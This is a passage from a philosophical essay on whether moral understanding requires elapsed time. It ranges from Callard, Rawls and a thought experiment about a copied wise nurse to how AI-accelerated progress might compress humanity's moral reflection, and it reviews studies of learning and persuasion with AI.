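She argues that reasoning alone can't give someone a new value. Suppose a woman realises that, as a feminist, she ought to care about a form of political activism that doesn't interest her. This realisation doesn't make her value it. To do that she would have to act, practise and fail, often without knowing what success would look like. A mentor can help, but can't learn the value for her. A patient can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor because she knows that she wants a cure, whereas an aspirant can't be sure that she wants the value until she has it.

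This is a good argument that people can't acquire a value just by following a proof. It shows less about elapsed time, because an activity can be extended in time and still go quickly. The time is also spent aspiring to the value, and someone who got there faster could end up with the same value, just as a pilgrim who walks for three months and a passenger who flies both end up in Rome.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that people can't fully know in advance. Someone who has never tasted durian, a pungent fruit, can't learn what it tastes like from a description. Some experiences also change what a person cares about. A woman deciding whether to have a child can read other parents' reports, but Paul argues that they can't tell her what it would be like to love her own child, or how far her priorities would change. If she is right, people may not grasp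 some of the reasons that move parents until they become parents themselves. But Paul's argument depends on having the experience, however long it takes, and tasting durian takes only a few seconds.

In practice, new parents usually have some preparation. Thomason's *Aspiration*, another review of Callard's book, explains that people who decide to have children go through a gradual process, with fits and starts, in which they imagine being parents, try to learn about it and watch other people's children. The decision is one moment within this longer change. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, earlier work on transformative choices pictures a single decision after which the change simply unfolds. Callard rejects that picture.

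### Moral insight that comes suddenly

Some moral changes do seem to happen at once. Sophie Grace Chappell's *Epiphanies* (2022) defends the importance of such moments in ethics. Chappell describes an epiphany as an overwhelming experience in which the value of something becomes plain, often suddenly. It seems to come from outside the person, teaches them something new and demands a response.

George Orwell's essay *A Hanging* (1931) describes a moment of moral insight. The narrator, a colonial official in Burma, is walking behind a condemned man to the gallows when the prisoner steps slightly aside to avoid a puddle. The narrator says he had never realised until then what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man. He can also explain what he has seen. The prisoner's body and mind are working just as his own are, and in two minutes one of the party will be gone.

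Whether or not it happened exactly as Orwell wrote it, the narrator meets much of Hills's test, because he can give a reason that applies to any execution of a healthy person. If moral understanding could only come gradually, we would expect him to have had only a strong feeling at that point.

He may still have needed long preparation. The other officials saw the same man on the same path, and the essay gives no sign that the puddle changed their minds. The narrator may have responded differently because of years of unease about his work, or just because he was looking at the prisoner's feet. Murdoch thought that earlier habits of attention largely determine what we choose, so that by the time a crucial choice arrives, "most of the business of choosing is already over".

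Callard is more sceptical of the moments themselves. She accepts that someone may first encounter a new value suddenly, at a concert or in a church, but thinks the encounter is only a beginning. Years later, the music lover will say how little she knew that evening about what was valuable in the music. This seems right about classical music, where much of the value lies in distinctions that a beginner can't hear. It seems less true of the hanging, where the narrator already knew what a living body was and what death was. A person who has all the parts of a moral reason but hasn't put them together may need only a moment to do so, like the solver who finally thinks of putting the fourth tree on a mound.

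But as with any flash of insight, the force of a moral vision doesn't prove it true. A man listening to a demagogue may suddenly feel that he sees how foreigners are ruining his country. To find out whether he is right, he would have to test the new view against other cases and his other beliefs.

### Why a judgement should be stable

John Rawls described a method for this kind of testing in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It begins with *considered judgements*, the moral judgements people make when their sense of justice is least likely to mislead them. He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

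The next step is to look for principles that would explain these judgements. Suppose a woman is confident that the landlord was wrong to turn away foreigners, but also accepts that owners may do as they like with their property. She has to give something up. She might limit the principle, so that owners may not refuse people a home because of where they were born. Then she tries the limited principle on another case, such as a widow who wants to let her spare room only to women, and adjusts the principle or her judgement again. When her principles and judgements fit together, she has reached what Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. He thought it might not last, since a new case could upset it.

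The method has to start from judgements that people have some reason to trust. In an earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls therefore also required evidence that these judgements were stable, meaning that competent judges had made the same judgement on similar cases at other times and places. If someone condemns a lie on Monday and excuses the same lie on Thursday, a principle that fits Monday's judgement may reflect the circumstances of that day more than the morality of lying. This condition would exclude the judgements that people reversed within a week in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment.

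A stable judgement can still be wrong, as the landlord's was for thirty years. Evidence of stability needn't take long to collect, because Rawls's condition covers other judges as well as other times, and several people could answer on the same afternoon. Their agreement would show that the judgement doesn't depend on one person's passing mood, but they might all share a prejudice or change their minds by next year.

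### A copy of a wise person

Everyone in these examples has a long past, even the narrator who changes his mind at the sight of a puddle. Philosophers therefore can't use real cases to decide between the causal claim and the constitutive one, and have to imagine a case about which the two claims lead to different conclusions.

Suppose that Ruth, a seventy-year-old retired hospice nurse, is as wise about moral matters as anyone alive, and that a freak accident produces an exact physical copy of her. The copy has Ruth's dispositions and seems to remember Ruth's forty years of nursing, but she has existed for one minute. A young nurse asks her whether to tell a dying man that his son has refused to visit. The copy answers exactly as Ruth would have. She asks what the man already suspects, explains why a comforting lie might leave him waiting for days, and suggests how to tell him.

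The case that the copy understands is simple. She has all six of Hills's abilities and can use them in cases new to both her and Ruth. She notices what Ruth would notice, so she also has the "eye" that Aristotle thought came with experience. She even seems to know what it is like to sit with a dying patient. David Lewis argued in 1988 that experience is the usual way to gain such knowledge but not the only possible one, since neurosurgery could in principle leave the same traces in the brain. Someone who denies that the copy understands can't name a moral task that she would do worse than Ruth. If she does understand, elapsed time is only the usual cause of moral understanding.

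The opposing case takes several forms, all of which appeal to the missing history of Ruth's copy. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning turning a dead tree in a swamp into a replica of himself. He held that the replica couldn't recognise his friends or mean anything by its words, because it had never met the friends or learned the words. By the same argument, Ruth's copy doesn't mean anything by "cruel", but this applies equally to words like "kettle", so the argument gives no special reason to think that moral understanding needs a past. Her words would presumably also gain meaning as she talked to people and used things like kettles.

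Bergqvist (2018), in *Moral Perception, Thick Concepts and Perspectivalism*, reads Murdoch and Nietzsche as holding that people's concepts shape what they experience, and that people have these concepts as "situated historical agents". But much of the history behind a concept like cruelty belongs to a language and a culture, and Ruth didn't live through most of it. A creature with no history of its own might therefore still see cruelty as we do.

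The copy's evidence is a more serious problem. Ruth believes that dying people often fear loneliness more than pain because hundreds of them told her so. Nobody has told the copy anything, so her belief is true only by luck, and many philosophers would deny that such a belief counts as knowledge. If they are right, the copy understands why something is wrong without, strictly speaking, knowing that it is, which is the reverse of Eleanor's case. Sliwa can't accept this combination, because she identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong. She would have to decide whether an ability that works reliably from now on still counts if the person got it by accident. It seems odd to say it doesn't, since we don't normally ask how someone got an ability before we agree that they have it.

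The strongest opposing argument concerns ownership. Callard quotes the philosopher Robert Noggle, who contrasts changes that grow intelligibly out of what a person already cares about with changes caused by injury or "nefarious brain surgery". Noggle suggests that a radical enough change of the second kind may destroy one self and replace it with another. Callard adds that acquiring a new value is the aspirant's own work, unlike getting an ulcer or an inheritance. Ruth worked for her patience over decades, with difficult patients and many failures, while the copy has it without having done any of that work.

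This does show that the copy lacks something, since we can admire Ruth for becoming patient but can't admire the copy for that. But a person can understand a reason without deserving credit for understanding it. Nobody creates all of her own values either, so the copy is an extreme case of a condition everyone is partly in. Callard accepts that many of our values go back to early childhood, when other people managed our development, and we don't deny that a woman understands kindness just because her parents taught it to her before she could choose.

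What a person owes also depends on her real past. The copy may feel that she must apologise to Ruth's sister for a quarrel in 1994, but she has never quarrelled with anyone. She is wrong about this duty because she is wrong about the facts, and if somebody told her the truth, she would see why the apology was Ruth's to make.

The causal claim is therefore more convincing for moral understanding in the sense of grasping reasons and judging new cases. Someone can reasonably use "wisdom" to include having earned it, in which case the copy isn't wise, but her advice to the young nurse would be no worse.

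### What takes time and what takes experience

The causal claim means only that another route to Ruth's understanding is possible in principle. It doesn't make her years of nursing unnecessary, because no accident will ever give anyone else her dispositions. How much time another route would take depends on what those years contributed.

Some experience can come much faster than usual. A hospice nurse may sit with more dying people in a year than most of us do in a lifetime, so Aristotle's young man could acquire practical wisdom about death by twenty-five if he worked in a hospice. This must have limits, because someone who attends too many deaths may stop noticing the people. Still, years are a poor measure of experience, and a sixty-year-old who has avoided every difficult conversation may have less of it than someone much younger.

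Other experiences can't be sped up because their length is part of them. Nobody can find out in a week what it is like to look after a parent for three years, since carers in the third year may be worn down precisely because it is the third year. The same is true of living with an irreversible decision or bringing up a child to adulthood. A person needs elapsed time to have these experiences, but Ruth's copy would have whatever understanding they leave behind.

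M's jealousy may have needed time to fade, even if nothing of interest happened to her in the meantime. But a frank conversation might have helped her do in an hour what she managed alone in a year, or it might have made her defensive.

Nobody can find out whether a particular person's judgement will last without waiting. The woman with the ageing father can learn from experienced carers in one evening what tends to go wrong by the third year, but she will have to wait to discover whether she still thinks she was right to keep him at home.

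## How would AI compress moral reflection, and where would its human participants fall behind?

Some philosophers think humanity will soon face moral choices it can't take back, such as how to settle other star systems or what rights to give conscious machines. They propose that people first work out their values, in a period they call the *long reflection*.

### Ten thousand years to think

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord made the long reflection the second of three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of destroying itself, then works out what is worth achieving, and only then tries to achieve it. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker quotes an interview in which the philosopher William MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. MacAskill considers this a trivial delay for a species that might last billions of years.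 Ten thousand years is 0.001% of one billion years.

Ord has since explained his idea of the long reflection in a reply to Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He thinks people have been improving their morals for about three thousand years through philosophy, politics and religion, and he wants that untidy process to continue, ideally for thousands of years more. In the meantime, he would delay only radical technological steps, including superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), until the risk was low or people had found that it was unavoidable. The long reflection was therefore supposed to come before the kind of AI that could compress it.

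Stocker doubts that humanity could ever begin the long reflection. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and whether to have one is the kind of question the reflection is meant to settle. Groups would also be tempted to end the reflection early and claim the best parts of space before their rivals did.

Much faster reflection would avoid that temptation. Stocker cites an estimate that all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all that thinking in a millionth of a second. Stocker isn't reassured, because people would have to make many risky decisions before they had such a computer, and because moral philosophy may not be the kind of problem that more computation solves.

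### A century in a decade

There might also be time only for fast reflection. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Worldwide research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's.

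That growth makes little difference while AI does only a small share of research. Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work a year and AI does one, but AI's output grows tenfold each year. The total rises from 101 units to 110 after one year, 200 after two and 1,100 after three. In their summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say they would expect very rapid progress even if AI didn't improve itself and computing power stopped growing, as long as AI could do much of the work of human researchers.

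But progress doesn't increase in proportion to research effort, because researchers spend part of their time waiting for results. If a drug takes ten years to develop and four of those years are clinical trials, instant thinking would make development only two and a half times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, the trials could take no more than one of the ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress will be slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development, and faster where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation. Their forecast is therefore more convincing for mathematics and software than for medicine.

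It is least convincing for moral and political change. Their list of what the last century produced includes second-wave feminism, decolonisation and animal rights as well as penicillin and the transistor. Feminism needed arguments, but it also needed women to organise, take new jobs and raise daughters who expected to have such jobs. An AI system could write a thousand treatises on equality in a day without producing anyone who had grown up with equality. Stocker makes a related point about philosophers. The strengths of great books, like their flaws, may come from when and where they were written, which calls into question the usual assumption that Aristotle would have done better work if he hadn't lived in a slave society.

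This objection implies that the problem is worse. If AI speeds up invention more than it speeds up changes in how people live and think, new moral questions will arrive faster than people become ready to answer them.

### Decisions at human speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse call this *asymmetric acceleration*. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But people's thoughts, conversations and learning would not speed up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people living through all the inventions of the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of their normal waking time.

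They also imagine the Cuban missile crisis unfolding ten times faster, over 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help a lot, but they still expect the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to limit good decisions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also complains that institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

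Some of these limits are only rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that American regulators met to consider a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required at least 15 days' notice of the meeting. A legislature could shorten that notice, though outsiders would then have less time to prepare. Much of the time a decision takes isn't spent thinking. A minister may wait three weeks for a report and read it in an afternoon. If AI writes the report overnight, she can decide almost three weeks sooner without thinking any faster.

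People could also let AI make the decision, so that the speed of human thought wouldn't limit it. That may be acceptable for routing electricity, but not when people are meant to understand why a moral conclusion is right, because the fastest process would leave them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim about human limits is therefore strongest for moral decisions that people are meant to understand.

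### Letting AI compete while people think

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested a way for people to reflect slowly while technology moves fast. He distinguishes *deliberation*, in which people learn, talk and work out what they want, from *competition*, in which they make money, run campaigns and fight wars. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could each leave the competing to AI systems they trust, which would earn money for them and keep them safe while they thought at their own pace. Alice and Bob would later tell the systems how to use what the systems had gained.

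Christiano thinks the moral changes that people have most reason to trust come from talking, small adjustments and raising new generations. He guesses that each year of delay reduces the future's value by about a billionth. At that rate, MacAskill's 10,000-year delay would reduce it by about one part in 100,000.

Christiano sees difficulties with this. Alice and Bob can learn from each other only if they are open to influence, which could also let each manipulate the other. And if they talk slowly while their AI systems compete at full speed, one of them may become far more powerful before they reach an agreement. It would have been easier to promise each other fair treatment while neither knew who would win. When a reader asked about timing, Christiano said he had imagined at least ten years of human deliberation, perhaps as much as a generation, but that this might not be realistic. His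 best single guess was that people would first make some agreements quickly so that they could deliberate slowly afterwards, though he thought it more likely that something else would happen. Those early agreements would shape the slower deliberation that followed, including who took part.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these problems, objected that deliberation may have worked as well as it has only because societies competed. Those with better habits of reasoning conquered others or grew richer, and their habits spread. Without that pressure, beliefs might drift like fashions. He guessed that humanity could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that it would lose about 10% to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to mistakes that are harder to avoid. He agreed that competition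 corrects some errors, perhaps half of the first kind, but saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently.

Neither man had data for these figures. Wei Dai pointed to people close to him who had become certain that an American election was stolen, which shows that individuals can go badly wrong but not that they never recover. His objection still matters for any claim that people need more time, because if a community reasons badly, its mistakes may just spread further over another twenty years.

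### The calls of 2026 for a slower pace

Governments could instead slow the technology down. Several prominent people called for this in 2026, though few did so mainly to give people time to think about right and wrong.

In his encyclical of 25 May (a formal letter to the Church), Pope Leo XIV called for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities could still take part and ask questions, according to OSV News' *Magnifica Humanitas*. He also said that a more moral AI isn't enough if only a few people decide its morality. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo urges world to 'slow down' on AI* adds that he wanted AI companies to compete less intensely.

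In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support work on tools for slowing AI development. They wanted the option of more time to deal with risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that society might need time to "harden" against AI's new abilities (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). These reasons are mostly about safety, and a society can protect its hospitals from cyberattacks without becoming wiser about what it owes to conscious machines.

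In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei also puts safety first. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to make their models more reliable. He adds, more briefly, that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and a Chinese newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

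In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a complete pause but proposed laws to limit how fast companies use AI to build better AI. One idea is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can help develop its successors. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though he stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. He wants many years of slowdown, again mainly for safety. How much calendar time people will have is therefore partly a political choice, but the measures now under discussion would add months rather than the centuries Ord hoped for.

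### The same 336 hours on two schedules

Suppose a woman has 336 hours to think about whether some AI systems deserve moral rights. She could work eight hours a day for six weeks, or one hour a week for almost six and a half years. An AI system helps her by finding arguments, checking facts and explaining the best objections to her current view. Say finding and working through a serious argument takes her four hours alone and half an hour with the system's help.

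| | Eight hours a day | One hour a week |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 336 hours | 336 hours |
| Elapsed time | 6 weeks | About 6.5 years |
| Nights | 42 | About 2,350 |
| Arguments considered without AI | 84 | 84 |
| Arguments considered with AI | 672 | 672 |
| Arguments per night with AI | 16 | About 0.3 |
| Technological change at ten times the usual pace | About 14 months' worth | About 64 years' worth |

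With AI, she has eight times as many arguments to consider on either schedule, but no more nights to sleep on them. On the fast schedule, that means sixteen new arguments each night instead of two. No experiment has tested whether the sleeping brain can handle sixteen as well as it handles two. If replaying one problem leaves less replay for others, which Sanders and colleagues' results don't rule out, each argument would get less of it.

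She may miss new experience more than the nights of sleep, since sleep did little for single puzzles in the experiments. Of the four ways elapsed time could matter, new experience differs most between the two schedules. In six and a half years she might work alongside an AI system, lose a job to one or watch a lonely uncle become attached to one. In six weeks, she would learn about such things mostly from other people's descriptions.

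The slow schedule also leaves more time for uncounted work. If she thinks about the question for ten minutes a day on the bus, she adds 392 hours over the six and a half years, more than doubling her working time. On the fast schedule, the same habit adds seven hours. The extra hours alone might leave her wiser on the slow schedule.

The delay would also be a problem, since an hour a week is a sensible pace only if the decision will still be open when she finishes. If technology moved ten times as fast as usual, it would change as much during her six and a half years as it normally does in more than six decades. The AI systems she began by considering would be obsolete, and someone else might already have settled their legal status.

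A two-month delay, like the one Lifland estimates, would give someone on the fast schedule about 100 nights instead of 42, and she would work a little over three hours a day. Two extra years, the most that Amodei mentions, would add about 730 nights. Both fall far short of 2,350 nights, but either would let her put the question aside for a few weeks and come back to it.

### Author, judge and the person who must live by the conclusion

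How far people would fall behind also depends on their role in the reflection. Suppose 100 citizens and an AI system spend six weeks considering whether grown children have a duty to care for frail parents at home. They conclude that children have this duty unless fulfilling it would ruin the children's own lives.

An *author* of that conclusion has to understand how the reasons led to it. She should be able to say why the group made an exception for ruined lives but not ruined holidays, and which objection came closest to changing the result. She can use help, as a historian uses research assistants, but she falls behind as soon as the system produces more arguments than she can read. If it generates 100,000 and she has time for 672, she sees fewer than 1%. Whatever selects those 672 then has a large share of the authorship, even if she writes every word of the final statement.

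This may be the easiest role to accept losing. Most people who condemn slavery did not work out the case against it themselves, but they can still understand why it is wrong.

A *judge* has to follow arguments she may not have thought of herself, test them against cases she feels sure about and reject any conclusion that fails. She also has to know when her own judgement is unreliable. People can often check a mathematical proof they could never have found, but moral arguments rarely allow such a definite check. In Herec and colleagues' experiments, students barely distinguished a strong moral argument from a weak one, and two minutes' reflection didn't help. Six weeks' reflection might help, but nobody has tested this.

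A persuasive system would make the judge's task harder, because if it could convince her of either answer, her agreement would be poor evidence for the one it argued for. Wei Dai thinks people are easily misled by flattery and plausible philosophy, and bad at noticing how weak their own philosophy is. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he concludes that they can't yet safely build powerful AI, oversee it or serve as the model for its values. He considers the long reflection misnamed, because a lack of time to think isn't people's main problem. Ord replied that he sees correcting such flaws and the long reflection as parts of the same thing, though he hadn't explicitly thought about many of the flaws when he wrote his book. If Wei Dai is right, more nights would help the judge only if she used them to improve her judgment.

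The *person who must live by the conclusion* needs a different kind of understanding. The daughter has to recognise what the duty requires of her when her father starts hitting her, or when her own child falls ill in the same month. The citizens may not have discussed either case, so she has to understand the reason behind the rule. She also needs some idea of what keeping to it will be like in the third year. Pope Leo XIV, in *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, writes that people grow over time "through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity", whereas AI adapts statistically to data. Whatever AI can or can't understand, carers surely do learn much of what they know in this way.

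Most of the people in this position would not have taken part in the deliberation. The 100 citizens at least had six weeks, while millions of sons and daughters would hear the result on the evening news. The gap between those who deliberated and everyone else could be wider than the gap between a fast deliberation and a slow one.

This gap may do little lasting harm when the decision is an ordinary law. Parliaments often pass laws before most people understand why, and can repeal them if living under them turns out badly. The daughter and thousands like her could report after three years that the exception was too narrow, and the citizens could meet again. But if people settled the ownership of distant star systems in six weeks, their decision might be irreversible by the time anyone had lived with it.

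## What could replace the time that people lose?

A six-week process can't give anyone three years of experience caring for a parent, but it might provide some of the benefits of longer reflection in other ways. Some of the possible substitutes have much more evidence behind them than others.

| What time can bring | Possible substitute | Evidence for the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from a wrong idea | A fresh participant, or a new way of presenting the question | Some, from puzzles, if the new presentation is a better one |
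| Useful cues | Cues chosen by AI | Mixed: hints help some solvers, while others ignore them or go astray |
| Nights of sleep | Several questions in rotation, so that each gets more nights | Weak: experiments cover a single night, and sleep did little for single puzzles |
| Spaced learning | Sessions a week or more apart | Strong for memory, weaker for applying ideas to new cases |
| Checks on stability | Repeated judgements, from the same people and from others | Good at exposing unsettled answers, no help in choosing between them |
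| Lived experience | Testimony or simulation | Weak: a simulation has changed beliefs, with little sign of a change in values |

Someone who joins a discussion late hasn't spent a month repeating "he will never forgive me", so she may see an option that the others have stopped considering. But she also lacks what they have learned, and if they brief her, they may pass on their fixation along with the facts. It would be safer to show her the case first and the group's conclusions afterwards.

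Presenting the question differently may also help, for example by asking the daughter what her father would choose if she were the frail one. But the new presentation has to suit the problem better than the old one. Switching from paper to chains helped people with the necklace puzzle, while switching from chains to paper did not. People can't always tell beforehand whether a new presentation will suit the problem better.

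In a minute, an AI system could supply a cue that might take a month to turn up by chance. Cues have sometimes helped only people who knew to use them, so the system should probably say that it is offering one. In moral questions, whoever picks the cue also steers the answer. A story about a trial stay that went well pushes the daughter one way, and a story about one that ended in hospital pushes her the other, so she could ask for both.

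Spaced sessions and repeated judgements still need gaps of days or weeks, but that is far less time than the years people associate with moral wisdom. Three sessions held three weeks apart fit into six weeks, and a three-week gap is close to the best one Cepeda and colleagues found for remembering facts a year later.

Lived experience is the hardest to replace. Experienced carers can warn the daughter about what tends to go wrong, but if L. A. Paul is right, they can't tell her how far her own priorities would change. A simulation might come closer to lived experience, because she could act and see the results.

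### A conversation with 1930

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, tried to simulate a moral outlook that hardly anyone alive has held as an adult. Each of their 240 participants, in the United States and Britain, talked with either Talkie, an AI model trained only on English text published before 1930, or GPT-5.5, a modern model. Participants had to predict how their model would complete sentences on contested subjects, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household.

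Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good today, and how much people did a century ago. Many people think morals have declined, though repeated surveys give little sign of it. Among those who talked with the 1930 model, the average rating for a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66. In the other group, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Neither group noticeably changed its rating of people today.

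The conversation with the 1930 model had much less effect on people's own values. Participants were more likely than the control group to say it had changed how they saw the past and present, but not clearly more likely to say it had made them reconsider their own values (d = 0.12). One participant came away from the half hour with a good question, though not an answer, and wrote of wondering "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking".

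The researchers measured these outcomes minutes after a single session, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted even a day. The two models also differed in size and style, and participants knew which kind they were talking to. Talkie's training text over-represents people who could write and publish, so its answers are a poor guide to what everyone else believed in 1930.

A bigger limitation for moral reflection is that participants observed an outlook without having to live under it. A woman who found what the model wrote about married women's work outrageous could close the window and go back to her own job.

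### What people still understand when the AI is gone

Several of the substitutes rely on AI to find cues, explain arguments or check facts. If people forget everything the AI gave them once they close the program, they will have reached a conclusion without much understanding. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results about how serious this risk is.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed results from 55 computer science students who did three programming tasks with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (scoring 89% against 69%) but recalled less of the work immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). The gap in recall hardly changed over the two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less at the start rather than forgotten faster.

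Other experiments have found similar drawbacks. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse in an exam than students who had practised without it. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Wiles and colleagues found that consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4 but afterwards knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

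In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students were randomly assigned to work with or without AI access. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead of the control group's 50.0%, and graders gave higher marks to the new essays they wrote without AI.

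Most of these students used AI as a tutor, and their gains tended to last. The 9% of AI users who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays at first but had lost that advantage a week later. This comparison is weak because students chose how to use AI, and the most motivated may have chosen to be taught. The 9% is also only about seven people, if about half the sample had access.

Meta-analyses haven't settled whether generative AI helps people learn. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found an average effect on learning of 0.14 across ten studies of programming education, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. Another meta-analysis, of 69 studies, reported a much larger gain of 0.7, but according to *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026), this figure probably reflects how well students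 did their tasks rather than what they learned. Early gains can also disappear. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), people who had used ChatGPT or Google for basic tasks did better at first than people with an electronic textbook, but neither better nor worse three weeks later.

Who makes the first attempt may matter more. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people read documents of varying reliability about a civic problem and wrote an essay defending a decision. Some had ten minutes and others had thirty. They had access to an AI chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

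With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who began on their own. With thirty minutes, those who began on their own wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. The extra twenty minutes helped them a great deal but did little for the others. Organisers who win more time for a panel may therefore waste it if they hand over the AI's analysis on the first morning. But the experiment lasted minutes rather than weeks, and its critical-thinking scores don't measure whether anyone reached a wiser decision.

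Two other studies suggest that people should do some of the work themselves. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes an experiment by Wong and Qiu in which people who thought of their own ideas before turning to ChatGPT did best on a later creative task without it. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026), Akgun and Toker spent seven weeks following 89 statistics students who had practice sessions with AI. Students who were given questions adapted to their earlier answers averaged 78 out of 100 on the final test, while those who could ask the AI whatever they liked averaged 67. All the students had their sessions on the same timetable, so spacing can't explain the difference.

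To explain results like these, Trattner proposes that people learn to judge mainly by checking the evidence themselves. An assistant that is always right gives them little reason to check, so it may teach them less than one that sometimes makes mistakes. Trattner has simulated this but not yet tested it on people. The theory suggests asking learners which change in the facts would reverse a verdict, a useful exercise because someone who has merely copied the verdict can't answer.

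The citizens considering care for frail parents could try the same thing. Suppose the AI has concluded that a woman must look after her father at home. Would she still have to if he became violent, if she had to cancel a holiday, or if he had voted for a party she dislikes? A citizen who understands the reason for the conclusion can tell which of these facts would change it and defend her answers. But Trattner's learners receive a correct explanation after every attempt, and nobody can promise that for a moral question.

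All these experiments tested factual knowledge, technical skills or general reasoning, and most of the tests took place within a few weeks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which describes a way to test what people can judge without AI, notes that a test after one week doesn't establish effects over months. Better AI could also improve or worsen the results, since a system that explains more clearly probably also writes better essays, which are more tempting to use.

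### Tools made for one sitting

If people are to return to a question over several weeks, their tools should help them see what they thought before. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) reviewed 134 interactive systems from the past thirty years and scored how well each supports reflection. Twelve were systems for working or deciding with AI, and only one of these gave any support for reflection over time.

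Akhtar chose the twelve as examples of AI help with decisions and writing, not reflection, so they don't show that AI systems for reflection neglect time. Akhtar says that a fair comparison would need a systematic sample of recent AI tools for reflection. The shortage also extends beyond AI. Of the 22 systems of all kinds whose main aim was reflection, designers built only five for use over months or years.

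Akhtar also found that systems scored higher on the other qualities when users set the pace. Part of that link comes from the scoring, which penalises the prompts that system-paced designs tend to send, but the link remained when Akhtar left that item out. This finding is a reason to let people ask for pauses as well as imposing pauses on them.

### Persuasion and a second look

People tend to follow AI advice whether or not it is good. In one of three experiments by Shaw and Nave that Trattner describes, correct AI advice raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points, while bad advice lowered it by about 15. Akhtar cites another study in which language models with built-in opinions shifted users' views without the users noticing.

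An AI system can also persuade people of the truth without making them better at recognizing it on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a month-long study in which conversations with a chatbot corrected people's false beliefs. But when people judged new items on their own afterwards, their accuracy fell from session to session. The study had no comparison group, as Trattner notes, so boredom or harder items might explain the fall.

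How long a new view lasts doesn't show where it came from. The voters in Miami kept theirs for three months after a ten-minute conversation on the doorstep, and a demagogue's listeners might do the same. A view may also fade because someone has forgotten a good argument for it. But a delay does give people a chance to check a new view. The daughter can try to explain hers to her brother without the system's help, and ask a second system for the best case against it.

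A panel could make a stricter check. Suppose 100 citizens are split at random into two halves. The AI argues to one half that children have a duty to care for their parents, and to the other half that they don't. The halves will probably disagree that evening, which is reasonable because they have heard different arguments. The next day, each half hears the other case. Three weeks later, all 100 vote privately. If 70% of the first half but only 40% of the second accept the duty, the difference is too large to put down to chance. Both halves have heard the same arguments by then, so the order in which they heard them must still be affecting their votes.

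Memory could spoil this kind of check. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people wrote down ideas and sentences with or without a chatbot, and a week later they had to say which were their own. They often got it wrong. A citizen who comes back after three weeks might therefore mistake the system's argument for her own and take its agreement with her as confirmation. She should keep a dated record of who first suggested each reason.

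### Would it be enough to trust the AI?

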